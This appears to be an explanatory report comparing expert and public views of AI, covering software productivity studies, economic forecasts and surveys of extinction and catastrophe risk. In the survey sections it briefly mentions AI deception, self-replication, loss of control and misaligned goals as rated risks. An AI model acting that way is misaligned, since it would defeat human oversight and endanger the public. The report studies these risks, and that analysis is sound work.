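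A better measure of the public's influence would include whether people can find out that an AI system made a decision about them, how many appeal, how often they win, and whether public consultations ever change a policy.

### Why do experts and the public disagree?

One explanation is that the public lacks information. People are more often unsure than experts about AI's effects, and they may not know about medical uses that experts see every day. Only 33% of the public expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 62% of experts, perhaps because fewer of them follow progress in self-driving vehicles. The public also tends to forecast slower AI progress than experts do.

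Americans have heard more about AI, but this hasn't made them more excited about it so far. The share who had heard a lot about AI nearly doubled between 2022 and 2025, while the share who were more excited than concerned stayed at about a tenth from 2024 to 2025. Hearing about AI is different from understanding it, though, and much of what people heard may have been about accidents and job losses.

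The other explanation is that experts discount harms that will fall on other people. Three-quarters expected to benefit personally, and only 25% were highly concerned about job losses, compared with 56% of the public. Experts were more likely than the public to expect truck drivers to lose work, so they can't simply have overlooked the harm. They may have assumed that drivers will find other jobs, or decided that the gains are worth it. In a Delphi study of AI risks, experts judged users the most exposed to harm and developers the most responsible for dealing with it.

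Differences among experts also suggest that knowledge doesn't fully explain people's views of AI. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at companies. The two groups differed much less about AI's overall effect, which 63% of company experts and 55% of university experts expected to be positive. If a financial stake in AI were the main cause of optimism, the university experts' views should be much closer to the public's. Experts could also be more optimistic because optimistic people are more likely to enter the field, even if the public isn't ignorant and experts aren't self-interested.

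Experiments could help separate these explanations. Researchers could give a random half of a public sample accurate information about what AI systems do well and badly, then test what everyone has learned. If the informed half moved towards the experts' views, lack of information would explain part of the gap. If they scored better on the test but felt the same about AI, lack of information probably wouldn't explain it. Researchers could also show a random half of the experts detailed evidence about who loses work and how those people fare afterwards. A sharp fall in their optimism would suggest that they had been giving those losses too little weight. The comparison groups would need something neutral to read, because even a prompt can change opinions. In the University of Exeter study, people who were asked to think about decisions made by AI later judged human decision-makers more harshly.

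It would also help to ask separately how likely an effect is, how good or bad it would be, and who would bear it. The German study did part of this by asking about each of likelihood, risk and benefit. It found that experts put benefits first, which is consistent with the two groups weighing the same outcomes differently. But experts might also have good technical reasons to think a risk is manageable, so the study doesn't show that different weighing is the reason.

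The cause of the gap affects what governments should do. If the cause is ignorance, courses and public information would narrow it. They would do little for a truck driver who understands self-driving vehicles but objects to losing his job. Retraining, compensation or a vote on how his employer introduces the vehicles would help him more.

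## Which near-term benefits do experts agree on?

Experts who disagree about the dangers of AI mostly expect the same benefits from it in the next few years: progress in science and medicine, more productive software and office work, stronger cyber defence and better public services. The evidence is best for software, because programmers leave detailed records of what they produce. Experts agree much more about the direction of these effects than about their size or who will gain.

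Even people who worry about catastrophe share this optimism. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It also calls the potential benefits enormous and lists useful applications in science, health, agriculture and knowledge work. Bengio and colleagues write mainly about risks, but they also describe significant benefits. Their senior advisers range from Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, to Arvind Narayanan, who is sceptical of such warnings. Bengio helps lead both this group and the UN panel, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the groups had separate leaders. But the American experts in Pew's survey were also very hopeful about medicine.

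### What happens when programmers use AI

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study of a single company, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for checking before it joins the main version. The average active developer submitted 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, slightly more than double.

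AI probably didn't cause all of that increase. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months for coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. This removes the effect of anything that changed for everyone, such as a new company policy, and their main estimate becomes 1.46 times rather than 2.09. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer first used AI, and the rest of the gain came as developers used it more. That later gain is less certain, because productive developers may simply use AI more. Estimates of the average effect of adopting AI from other statistical methods range from 14% to 42%, and the lowest were not statistically significant at the 5% level.

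The extra code also created more work for reviewers. The company's developers produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many to check. The company coped by handing much of the checking to AI. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes, so quality doesn't seem to have collapsed. Slower damage, such as code that nobody understands well enough to maintain, could take years to appear.

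He and colleagues consider the company an unusually favourable case and treat their estimates as an upper bound for the industry. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, and its spending on one of them rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Much of its code was also new. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code collections started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% gain could be due to chance. A bank or tax office that runs on decades-old software should probably expect a gain closer to 12%.

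### Why output can double while finished products barely rise

More pull requests don't necessarily mean more useful software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured output at six stages of production, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools.

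| Stage of production | Output after adopting AI tools, as a multiple of output without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

The study's best-known figures are a 180% rise in coding activity, measured in commits, and a 30% rise in releases. Only the first figure includes agents that work alone for long periods. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers didn't calculate those agents' effect on releases because the agents can't release software themselves. Without them, the rise in commits is 140%, still several times the rise in releases.

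For example, suppose a team writes 20 features a month and has enough reviewers to check 24. AI then doubles the number the team writes to 40. If every feature must be checked before release, the team can release only 24 a month. Its releases rise by 20%, and 16 more features are left waiting for review each month.

In real teams, the limit is less rigid, because better code may need less checking. Demirer and colleagues use a formula that allows for this. If output at one stage grows by a factor *A*, and people's effort at the next stage stays the same, output at the next stage grows by a factor

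*G* = (*θ* × *A*^*ρ* + 1 − *θ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Here *θ* measures how much a stage depends on what it receives from the previous stage rather than on people's effort. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily extra material from the previous stage can replace that effort. When *σ* is 0, extra material can't replace any effort, as in the example of the team. Demirer and colleagues estimate *σ* at 0.25, which is low and makes *ρ* equal to −3.

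If *θ* is 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, and AI doubles output at one stage, output rises by 21% at the next stage and by 9% at the one after that. Even if AI produced unlimited code, the next stage would gain only 26%. The formula assumes people don't change how they work, but a sensible manager would move some programmers from writing to reviewing. AI could also take over more of the later stages, as it did with reviewing at the company He and colleagues studied. The limit on the gains therefore depends on how firms organise the work and which steps still need a person.

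Users may gain even less than the rise in releases suggests. Demirer and colleagues examined four software marketplaces, including the Apple and Google app stores, and found more new apps overall. But total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, where the benefits could be larger.

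Other estimates vary widely. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-written code in the work of about 160,000 developers. They estimate that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States but has raised output by only 3.6%. Their study went online in January 2026, too early to reflect much of the rapid growth in AI-written code that He and colleagues observed after November 2025. Results from earlier experiments ranged from a 19% slowdown among experienced programmers to a 56% increase in speed on isolated tasks. Most researchers would now accept that AI helps programmers write more code, but an employer couldn't use these studies to predict its own gain to within a factor of five.

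### Other office work

For other office work, the best evidence of cause and effect comes from experiments. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly assigned 2,234 people to make adverts for a think tank, either with another person or with an AI agent. Those working with AI made 50% more adverts per person and wrote better text, while the all-human teams produced better images. Because assignment was random, these differences can't be explained by more productive people choosing to work with AI. However, making an advert is a short task with a clear end, while most office jobs involve meetings, approvals and other people's deadlines.

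Surveys of companies suggest that much of the gain does not show up in profits. The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026 for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Of those who used AI in their jobs, 80% said it had made them more productive, but only 37% of respondents attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI. That share was about the same as in 2025, even though the share of respondents at large firms who said their organisation was using AI agents beyond the trial stage rose from 27% to 40% over the same year.

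There are several possible reasons. People may overestimate how much AI helps them. He and colleagues note that early coding assistants had little or no measurable effect even though programmers liked them. The bottlenecks that hold back software releases may also hold back sales and customer service. About one in five respondents said running costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. AI could also bring a real benefit without raising profits. If every firm in an industry becomes more efficient, competition may force them all to cut prices, so customers would gain rather than shareholders.

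McKinsey advises companies on adopting AI, so it has an interest in finding that they need to reorganise. It has less reason to exaggerate how few of them profit from it. Its respondents were unusually senior. More than two in five of those who answered the questions about their own use of AI were top executives, who may know the company's finances well but see less of the daily work. The 37% is a share of respondents, who reported on their own organisations, although Tinkoff describes it in his commentary as a share of organisations.

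### Science and medicine

The scientific benefits that experts mention most often come partly from specialised systems. The United Nations panel's leading example is AlphaFold, which has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. More than 3 million researchers now use it. AlphaFold does one kind of task and can't write a letter or plan an experiment. Its success shows that AI can speed up science, but is weaker evidence about the general-purpose systems that most of the debate is about.

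The panel also reports that agents running automated chemistry laboratories have sped up the discovery of new materials more than tenfold, and that AI may have cut the work of sifting through research papers by about 60% in some settings. Both gains come at an early stage of research, so here too the other stages limit how much time AI saves overall. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, and researchers spend the first of those years finding a promising molecule. If AI makes that step ten times faster, the drug arrives after 9.1 years instead of ten. AI would save far more time if it picked better molecules, because fewer drugs would then fail in trials on patients. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to follow AI-designed drugs through those trials and compare their failure rate with that of other drugs.

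The panel notes that radiologists have used AI to detect breast cancer earlier. Earlier detection usually helps, but screening can also find tumours that would never have caused harm, or find a cancer sooner without changing the outcome. The most convincing test of whether AI-assisted screening improves health would randomly assign women to it or to ordinary screening, then count advanced cancers, deaths and unnecessary biopsies over several years. Hospitals would also need enough biopsy appointments and surgeons to diagnose and treat the extra patients promptly.

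General-purpose AI has a more modest benefit in hospitals, where it reduces the time staff spend on documentation. A doctor can check a consultation summary while the patient is still in the room. According to the panel, about one in four chatbot conversations reportedly concerns health or wellness, and patients who ask a chatbot what is wrong with them often can't check the answer. The same system can therefore be useful for paperwork but risky for diagnosis, and experts who agree that "AI will help medicine" may have quite different uses in mind.

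### Cyber defence and public services

AI can find weaknesses in software, as OpenAI's model did in the Firefox browser. Defenders benefit only once a patch has been written, tested and installed on millions of machines. Attackers can use similar models, and they need just one unpatched flaw. Whether AI makes computers safer overall depends mainly on how quickly organisations install patches, which is a matter of staff and routine. A large technology company may take days, while a small hospital may take months. Successful break-ins and the time taken to patch known flaws would therefore be better measures of security than the number of flaws found.

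Benefits to public services are plausible but have less evidence behind them. The UN panel reports that front-line health workers in poorer areas deliver better care with tools adapted to local languages. Most figures on governments measure how many people use AI, not the results. Public First's survey of public servants, for example, doesn't measure whether citizens get faster or fairer decisions. A benefits office could find out by introducing an AI tool in some branches before others, then comparing waiting times, payment errors and successful appeals. Appeals matter because an office can speed up its decisions by wrongly refusing people.

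### How much will the economy grow?

Small gains across many jobs could add up to faster economic growth, and some of the most direct evidence of expert agreement is about growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes a survey of 560 people from October 2025 to February 2026: 401 members of the public, 69 prominent economists, 38 forecasters with a record of accuracy, and 52 people who work on AI at companies or in policy research. The median respondent in each group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with typical government and private forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. An extra half a percentage point a year would make the economy about 5% larger after a decade.

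The respondents gave this moderate figure even though the average economist saw a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026). Groups with the same median can also contain large disagreements, and published estimates cover a far wider range.

| Estimate | Effect on growth | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
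| Low estimates in the research literature | A few percent of extra GDP over a whole decade | AI remains similar to existing tools |
| Median forecast in every surveyed group | US growth of 2.5% a year | Substantial advances in AI by 2030 |
| Economists' forecast for rapid progress | US growth of 3.3% a year in 2030 and 3.5% in 2050 | AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030 |
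| "Explosive" growth | Growth that keeps accelerating | AI replaces human labour and speeds up the discovery of new ideas |

The first and last rows come from the literature review in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), and the figures for rapid progress come from a summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2026). Goldman Sachs's estimate falls between the extremes. In 2023 the bank estimated that AI could add 1.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, according to *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026). Over ten years, that would raise output per worker by about 16%, several times the gain in the low estimates.

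*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* attributes the range largely to AGI, which AI researchers expect and most economists don't. That can't be the whole explanation, because economists who were told to assume that AI would surpass people at most tasks by 2030 still forecast growth of only about 3.5%. They seem to expect other things to hold the economy back, such as regulation, construction times or jobs that customers want a person to do. In the formula for software, too, unlimited output at one stage produces only a limited gain at the next. Explosive growth would require AI to take over nearly every stage, including the checking. Cautious and optimistic forecasters therefore disagree about how many steps will still need people, as well as how capable AI will become.

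Faster growth would also have drawbacks. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* warns that explosive growth could be catastrophic for the environment, because nobody has found an easy way to separate economic activity from environmental damage.

### Who gains?

Experts are less confident that the benefits will be widely shared. In the rapid-progress scenario, economists expect the richest tenth of Americans to hold 80% of the country's wealth in 2050, up from 71% in 2025, Wladawsky-Berger reports. Similarly, most foreign-policy experts in the CFR survey expect the leading AI companies to gain more political leverage than any other non-state group.

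Unemployment forecasts understate the fall in employment that economists expect if AI progresses rapidly, because the official rate excludes people who have stopped looking for work. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* puts the median economist's forecast for unemployment in 2030 at 5% to 6%, however fast AI progresses. In the rapid scenario, economists expect unemployment to rise from 4% to 6% by 2050, while the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one falls from 62.6% to 55%. Together, these figures mean that about 52 in every 100 adults would be working, down from about 60. An ageing population would explain part of the fall.

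So far, companies have cut fewer jobs than they expected. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents at organisations using AI thought it would shrink their workforce over the following year. A year later, Tinkoff and colleagues found that only 14% reported such a reduction. Yet 39% now expect one in the coming year. They may be wrong again, or the cuts may be late. The UN panel sees a longer-term reason for hope in the fact that more than 60% of the jobs people did in 2018 had not existed in 1945. But those jobs appeared over seven decades, which is too long for someone who loses a job this year to wait.

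Young workers could be affected before total employment changes much, because an employer can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone. Studies conflict on which workers benefit most from AI. He and colleagues cite studies of writing and customer support in which less experienced workers gained most. If that is typical, AI could make beginners more worth hiring. But among programmers, Daniotti and colleagues found that the gains seemed to go to senior people. At the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by 27% among ordinary engineers and 42% among senior ones, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. One plausible reason for the conflict is that programmers need experience to spot errors in AI's answers, while beginners in customer support can use a good answer as it stands.

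When AI makes beginners more productive, a firm may hire more of them or get the same work from fewer. Separating AI's effect on employment from that of an ordinary downturn would require using payroll records to compare people of the same age, in the same kinds of firm, whose jobs AI affects to different degrees.

The gains may also be uneven between countries. The UN panel estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers and China has 15%. Countries without these supercomputers can still buy access to AI, but they have less influence over which languages it handles well and what it costs.

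### Why the benefits depend on adoption readiness

The UN panel says that countries need skills, data, suitable working methods and capable institutions to turn access to AI into useful services. It expects AI to follow the same pattern as business computers. From the 1970s to the 1990s, companies invested heavily in information technology, but those investments raised productivity only where firms also reorganised their work, trained their staff and let more people make decisions.

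McKinsey's results are consistent with this. Nearly three-quarters of the respondents who reported the largest financial gains said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned how they work, compared with a quarter of the others. The first group had only 92 people, and well-run companies may be better at everything, including AI. But the software studies suggest the same mechanism. If a planning office uses AI to draft permits in an hour, but one official must sign them all, applicants will wait nearly as long as before.

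The office could remove the signature, but adoption readiness and risk readiness can conflict here, because the human check that slows the work may also be the only thing that catches a serious mistake. The software company kept up with its own output partly by having people read less of the code. He and colleagues recommend that organisations plan for enough reviewers as well as enough AI, decide in advance which changes don't need a person's approval, and track what nobody checks any more.

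## How far apart are experts on longer-term risks?

Experts who expect similar near-term benefits from AI disagree widely about whether it could end in disaster. In the latest large survey of AI researchers, at least a quarter put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more. The headline results of different surveys also seem to conflict. One suggests that hardly any researchers worry about extinction, and another that about half see a serious chance of it. Most of that conflict comes from differences in the surveys' questions. The gap between 1% and 25% reflects a real disagreement, because those researchers answered nearly identical questions.

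### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the October 2023 survey. The team emailed everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI conferences and journals, and offered $50 for taking part. With 2,778 responses and a response rate of 15%, it was the largest survey of AI researchers up to then. A journal published the results in October 2025.

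In one question, respondents had to assume that machines would someday do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent also got one of three questions, chosen at random, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

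| What respondents estimated | Number who answered | Share who gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that surpass people at every task have an extremely bad long-run effect | 2,704 | 38% |
| AI causes extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 41% |
| AI causes extinction or disempowerment, with no time limit | 1,321 | 47% |
| People's inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment, with no time limit | 661 | 51% |

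The last two results put extinction from losing control of AI four percentage points higher than extinction from AI by any route, which can't be right because the first is included in the second. Different people answered each question, so the difference could be due to chance. Naming a cause may also make a disaster easier to imagine, and so seem more likely.

Many of these researchers, whether optimistic or pessimistic, saw a chance of the opposite extreme. While 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, nearly half of them gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Most of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

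AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), about 10% of the 19,874 people invited responded, and the researchers analysed 1,580 responses after removing those from people they had invited by mistake. Of the 1,489 who answered one of the three extinction questions, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The average was 18%, well above the median of 10%, because some people gave very high figures.

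The median answer to the general extinction question doubled between the two surveys, from 5% to 10%, but this exaggerates the change. People tend to answer in round numbers, and 47% had already answered 10% or more in 2023, so only a few more had to do so for the median to reach 10%. Across all three extinction questions, the share who answered at least 10% rose from about 47% to 51%. That is probably more than chance, but the response rate also fell by a third, so some of the rise may come from a change in who replied.

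The researchers' answers varied widely, with quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25%, and Hanania is right in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the median of 10% doesn't represent a shared view. But he goes too far in concluding that the field can't agree on anything, since 72% of the same researchers wanted more research on AI safety.

### How much wording matters

Researchers' answers about timing are even more sensitive to wording. In the 2024 survey, they gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about every occupation instead of every task, they gave 2098. An occupation is mostly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some researchers how many years it would take for the probability to reach 50%, and their combined answer was 17. They asked others for the probability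 after 10, 20 and 40 years, and those answers implied 34 years.

The wording of a question can greatly change the general public's answers. In one experiment, college graduates' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differed nearly a millionfold depending on how researchers asked. The much lower estimates came from people who had first seen examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning.

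AI researchers are probably less easily swayed, since most of them work with probabilities. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts' surveys, points out in its *FAQ* that someone who thinks the risk is one in a million would be more likely to enter 0% or 1% than 5%. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave figures similar to or slightly higher than the rest, although they had presumably come across other small risks by then. Grace knows of only one experiment like the one with lightning. Repeating it with AI researchers would be cheap and would show whether their 5% and 10% answers are stable.

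Different groups also disagree when asked the same question. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, all participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues report medians of 0.38% among forecasters with excellent records, 2% among experts on nuclear and biological risks, 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among people who study threats to humanity in general. These figures are lower than those in the AI Impacts surveys partly because they cover only literal extinction in this century. Wording can't explain why the AI experts' median was about eight times the forecasters'. However, the groups were small, and the AI experts' median could easily have been much higher or lower with different participants.

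### What researchers worry about most

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London surveyed AI researchers without asking them for probabilities. Their main aim was to learn whether the public debate reflects researchers' opinions. They collected the names of people who had posted AI papers online between January 2020 and February 2024, and invited 99,516 of them in the summer of 2024, without payment. The 7.6% response rate they report is the share who started the survey. They analysed 4,260 completed surveys, from 4.3% of the people invited.

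One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people answered it. The team sorted each answer into up to three of 51 categories. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk, meaning a catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI, came up in 3.4% of answers, or about 126.

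That figure depends partly on how the team categorized the answers. Separate categories covered worries about keeping AI aligned with human values and under control (4.0%), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%), and people losing their power or purpose (1.0%). AI Impacts would count some of these as comparable to extinction. All four categories together cover at most about 10% of the answers, and probably less, because one answer could fall into several. A fear that terrorists will use AI to design a virus would presumably count as malicious use, however many people the virus might kill.

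The respondents were fairly positive about AI as a whole. Only 9% thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in a separate survey.

Karanam, one of the team, answers the question in her title, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, with "Our survey suggests not". The survey doesn't show that, because respondents could name only one main worry and could still be very concerned about other dangers. O'Donovan and colleagues recommend that policymakers deal with risks that already concern the public rather than speculate about future ones. That may be sensible, but it doesn't follow from the 3.4%. Deciding which risks deserve money and attention also requires estimates of how bad each one could be and how much governments can do about it.

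### The Delphi study

Two research groups at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a Delphi study in which 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 risks, from discrimination to cyberattacks, over three rounds in late 2025. The panel consisted of AI researchers, policy advisers, technologists and governance specialists, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

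If governments and companies carry on as they are, the experts expect 18 of the 24 risks to have a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. They also considered a future in which institutions take practical, cost-effective precautions. That lowered every risk, but five still had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and all 24 had a more than 5% chance. The five were:

- dangerous capabilities, such as deception or self-replication
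- weapons and cyberattacks
- environmental harm
- inequality and unemployment
- centralisation of power.

In this study, a catastrophe means more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. An event can meet this definition and still fall far short of extinction. Hurricane Katrina, for example, caused more than $100 billion of damage in 2005. The low financial threshold probably explains why environmental harm and unemployment are among the five. Neither is a likely way for AI to kill a million people by 2030, but either could cost $100 billion, which is about a thousandth of the world economy.

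The study's results are also easy to misread as a single probability. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that the experts saw a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years, and places this next to Geoffrey Hinton's 10% chance that AI could kill everyone. But the experts estimated 24 separate probabilities. If 18 risks each had exactly a 10% chance and were independent of one another, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

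1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 85%.

If instead all 18 always happened together or not at all, the chance would be 10%. The true figure should be somewhere in between, because the categories overlap and share causes. For example, a race between companies could lead to both dangerous capabilities and cyberattacks. The experts' ratings therefore imply a more than 10% chance that AI causes some catastrophe, perhaps much more, but they aren't enough to calculate the exact figure.

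The experts disagreed about priorities. When they were asked to pick their top three concerns from 24 risks, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% centralisation of power and 22.1% disinformation. If they had picked at random, each risk would have been on 12.5% of the lists, so even the most popular choice was picked only about twice as often as it would have been by chance.

The experts considered users and the general public the most vulnerable. They rated information and national security as the most exposed sectors, followed closely by finance and insurance, where fraud and system failures can spread quickly. They gave most of the responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, so users would depend on institutions that most experts consider unprepared.

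Panellists saw one another's reasoning between rounds, which can correct mistakes but also means the final ratings aren't 272 independent opinions. Many panellists work on AI policy or AI risk, so they may take these dangers more seriously than the average AI researcher.

### How the results fit together

The three headline figures measure different things, and none of them is the probability of a catastrophe. The UCL team's 3% is a share of answers, AI Impacts' 38% to 51% is the share of researchers whose estimate passed a certain level, and the Delphi study's 18 of 24 is a number of risks.

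| Survey | What respondents had to do | What counted | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCL | Name the thing that worries them most | Any answer about existential risk | None given | 3% of answers |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Estimate a probability | Extinction or an outcome about as bad | 100 years or no limit | 38% to 51% of researchers gave at least 10% |
| Delphi study | Rate 24 risks | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage | Five years | 18 risks above 10% |

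One researcher could contribute to all three results without changing her views. Suppose she is certain that AI will make misinformation worse. She also sees a 20% chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will cost more than $100 billion by 2030, and a 10% chance that AI will eventually cause human extinction. When asked what worries her most, she writes "misinformation" because it is already happening. The UCL team would not count her as worried about existential risk. AI Impacts would count her among those who gave extinction at least a 10% chance, and the Delphi researchers would record cyberattacks as more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe. If every respondent shared her views, the UCL figure would be 0% and the AI Impacts figure would be 100%.

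Many real researchers seem to think roughly like this. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, as Portfolio reports. Only 46% and 43% thought the same of two scenarios in which powerful AI has the wrong goals. Yet about half of those surveyed put the chance of extinction or a similar outcome at 10% or more. In a separate survey of 2,352 AI scientists, which O'Donovan and colleagues cite, the largest group (41%) saw both high risks and high benefits in AI.

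Surveys also set very different thresholds for a catastrophe. The Delphi study's threshold for deaths is one million. The American security practitioners who gave loss of control a median probability of 33% were asked separately about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people. A 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, described in Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, asked about the deaths of at least a tenth of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people. Readers who compare the surveys' percentages are therefore comparing events of very different sizes.

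Researchers could learn how much of the difference comes from the questions by asking the same people all three in random order. If those who give extinction a 10% chance mostly name something else as their main worry, then the UCL and AI Impacts surveys measured different things about similar people. If respondents give much lower probabilities than AI Impacts found, the two surveys' samples must differ too.

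### Companies and universities

Researchers at companies and universities have broadly similar views on longer-term risks. Karanam reports that about the same share of each group named existential risk as their main worry. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar outcome was at least 5% in both groups. The UCL team also asked about training data, and 47% of university researchers and 43% of industry researchers said companies should need creators' explicit permission to train models on their text or images. The difference was not statistically significant.

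In the UCL survey, industry researchers were more likely than university researchers to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks. They were also more likely to name hype (7% compared with 4%) or jobs (9% compared with 7%) as their main worry. Pew found that university researchers trust AI companies much less than those companies' own experts do. The two groups seem to disagree more about whom to trust and how worried the public should be than about how likely the worst outcomes are.

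The evidence on industry is fairly weak. Only 23% of the UCL respondents worked in industry or government, so at most a few dozen people in that group can have named existential risk, which is too few to reveal a small difference. "Industry" also includes groups like a bank's fraud-detection team and a farm-robot company, and most people in it don't work on the most advanced models. The AI Impacts survey probably includes too few of those who do, because leading developers now publish less at the conferences it samples from.

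Some of those people have given their own estimates, which tend to be high. Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI with human values at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. The summary of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) attributes this estimate to Anthropic "researchers" and changes the period to "this decade", which has only a few years left. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also says at least 10%, and calls that an absurdly high number. Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). He gives no number or date, so his view can't be compared with survey results.

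Nanda's estimate comes from interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research recorded with current and former employees of leading developers. The interviewees aren't typical of their companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade approached people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were the most likely to agree, and that safety teams were overrepresented. Palisade had released 12 of its 22 interviews at the time. The interviews show that some well-informed insiders are very worried, but not how many of their colleagues agree.

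### Should AI develop more slowly?

Researchers are as divided about how fast AI should advance as they are about its dangers. AI Impacts asked them what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future.

| Preferred pace | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower | 35% | 34% |
| Current speed | 27% | 29% |
| Faster | 39% | 34% |

Overall support for slower progress hardly changed, but the share who wanted it "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%. Respondents had to assume that any change would affect every project equally, which removes the main practical objection to slowing down: that less careful competitors would carry on. Even so, only about a third wanted slower progress. Some of them might oppose a pause by a single company or country.

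Researchers who believe AI poses an extreme risk don't necessarily support slower progress. In 2024, about half of the researchers put the chance of extinction or a comparable outcome at 10% or more, so at least some of them must have preferred the current speed or a faster one. They may think that faster progress would bring cures that save more lives, or that AI's dangers depend more on safety research than on speed. In the UCL survey, researchers who considered AGI inevitable were more likely than others to name existential risk or the control of AI as their main worry, but also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. These may be different people within the same group, since only about 5% of those who considered AGI inevitable named such worries.

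The newest evidence suggests more support for slowing down, but it is limited. In the Cybernews poll of 103 researchers in October 2026, nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech. With so few respondents, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This may be the same poll, with those who wanted to stop development also counted. Of the Cybernews respondents, 48.5% still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, but 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

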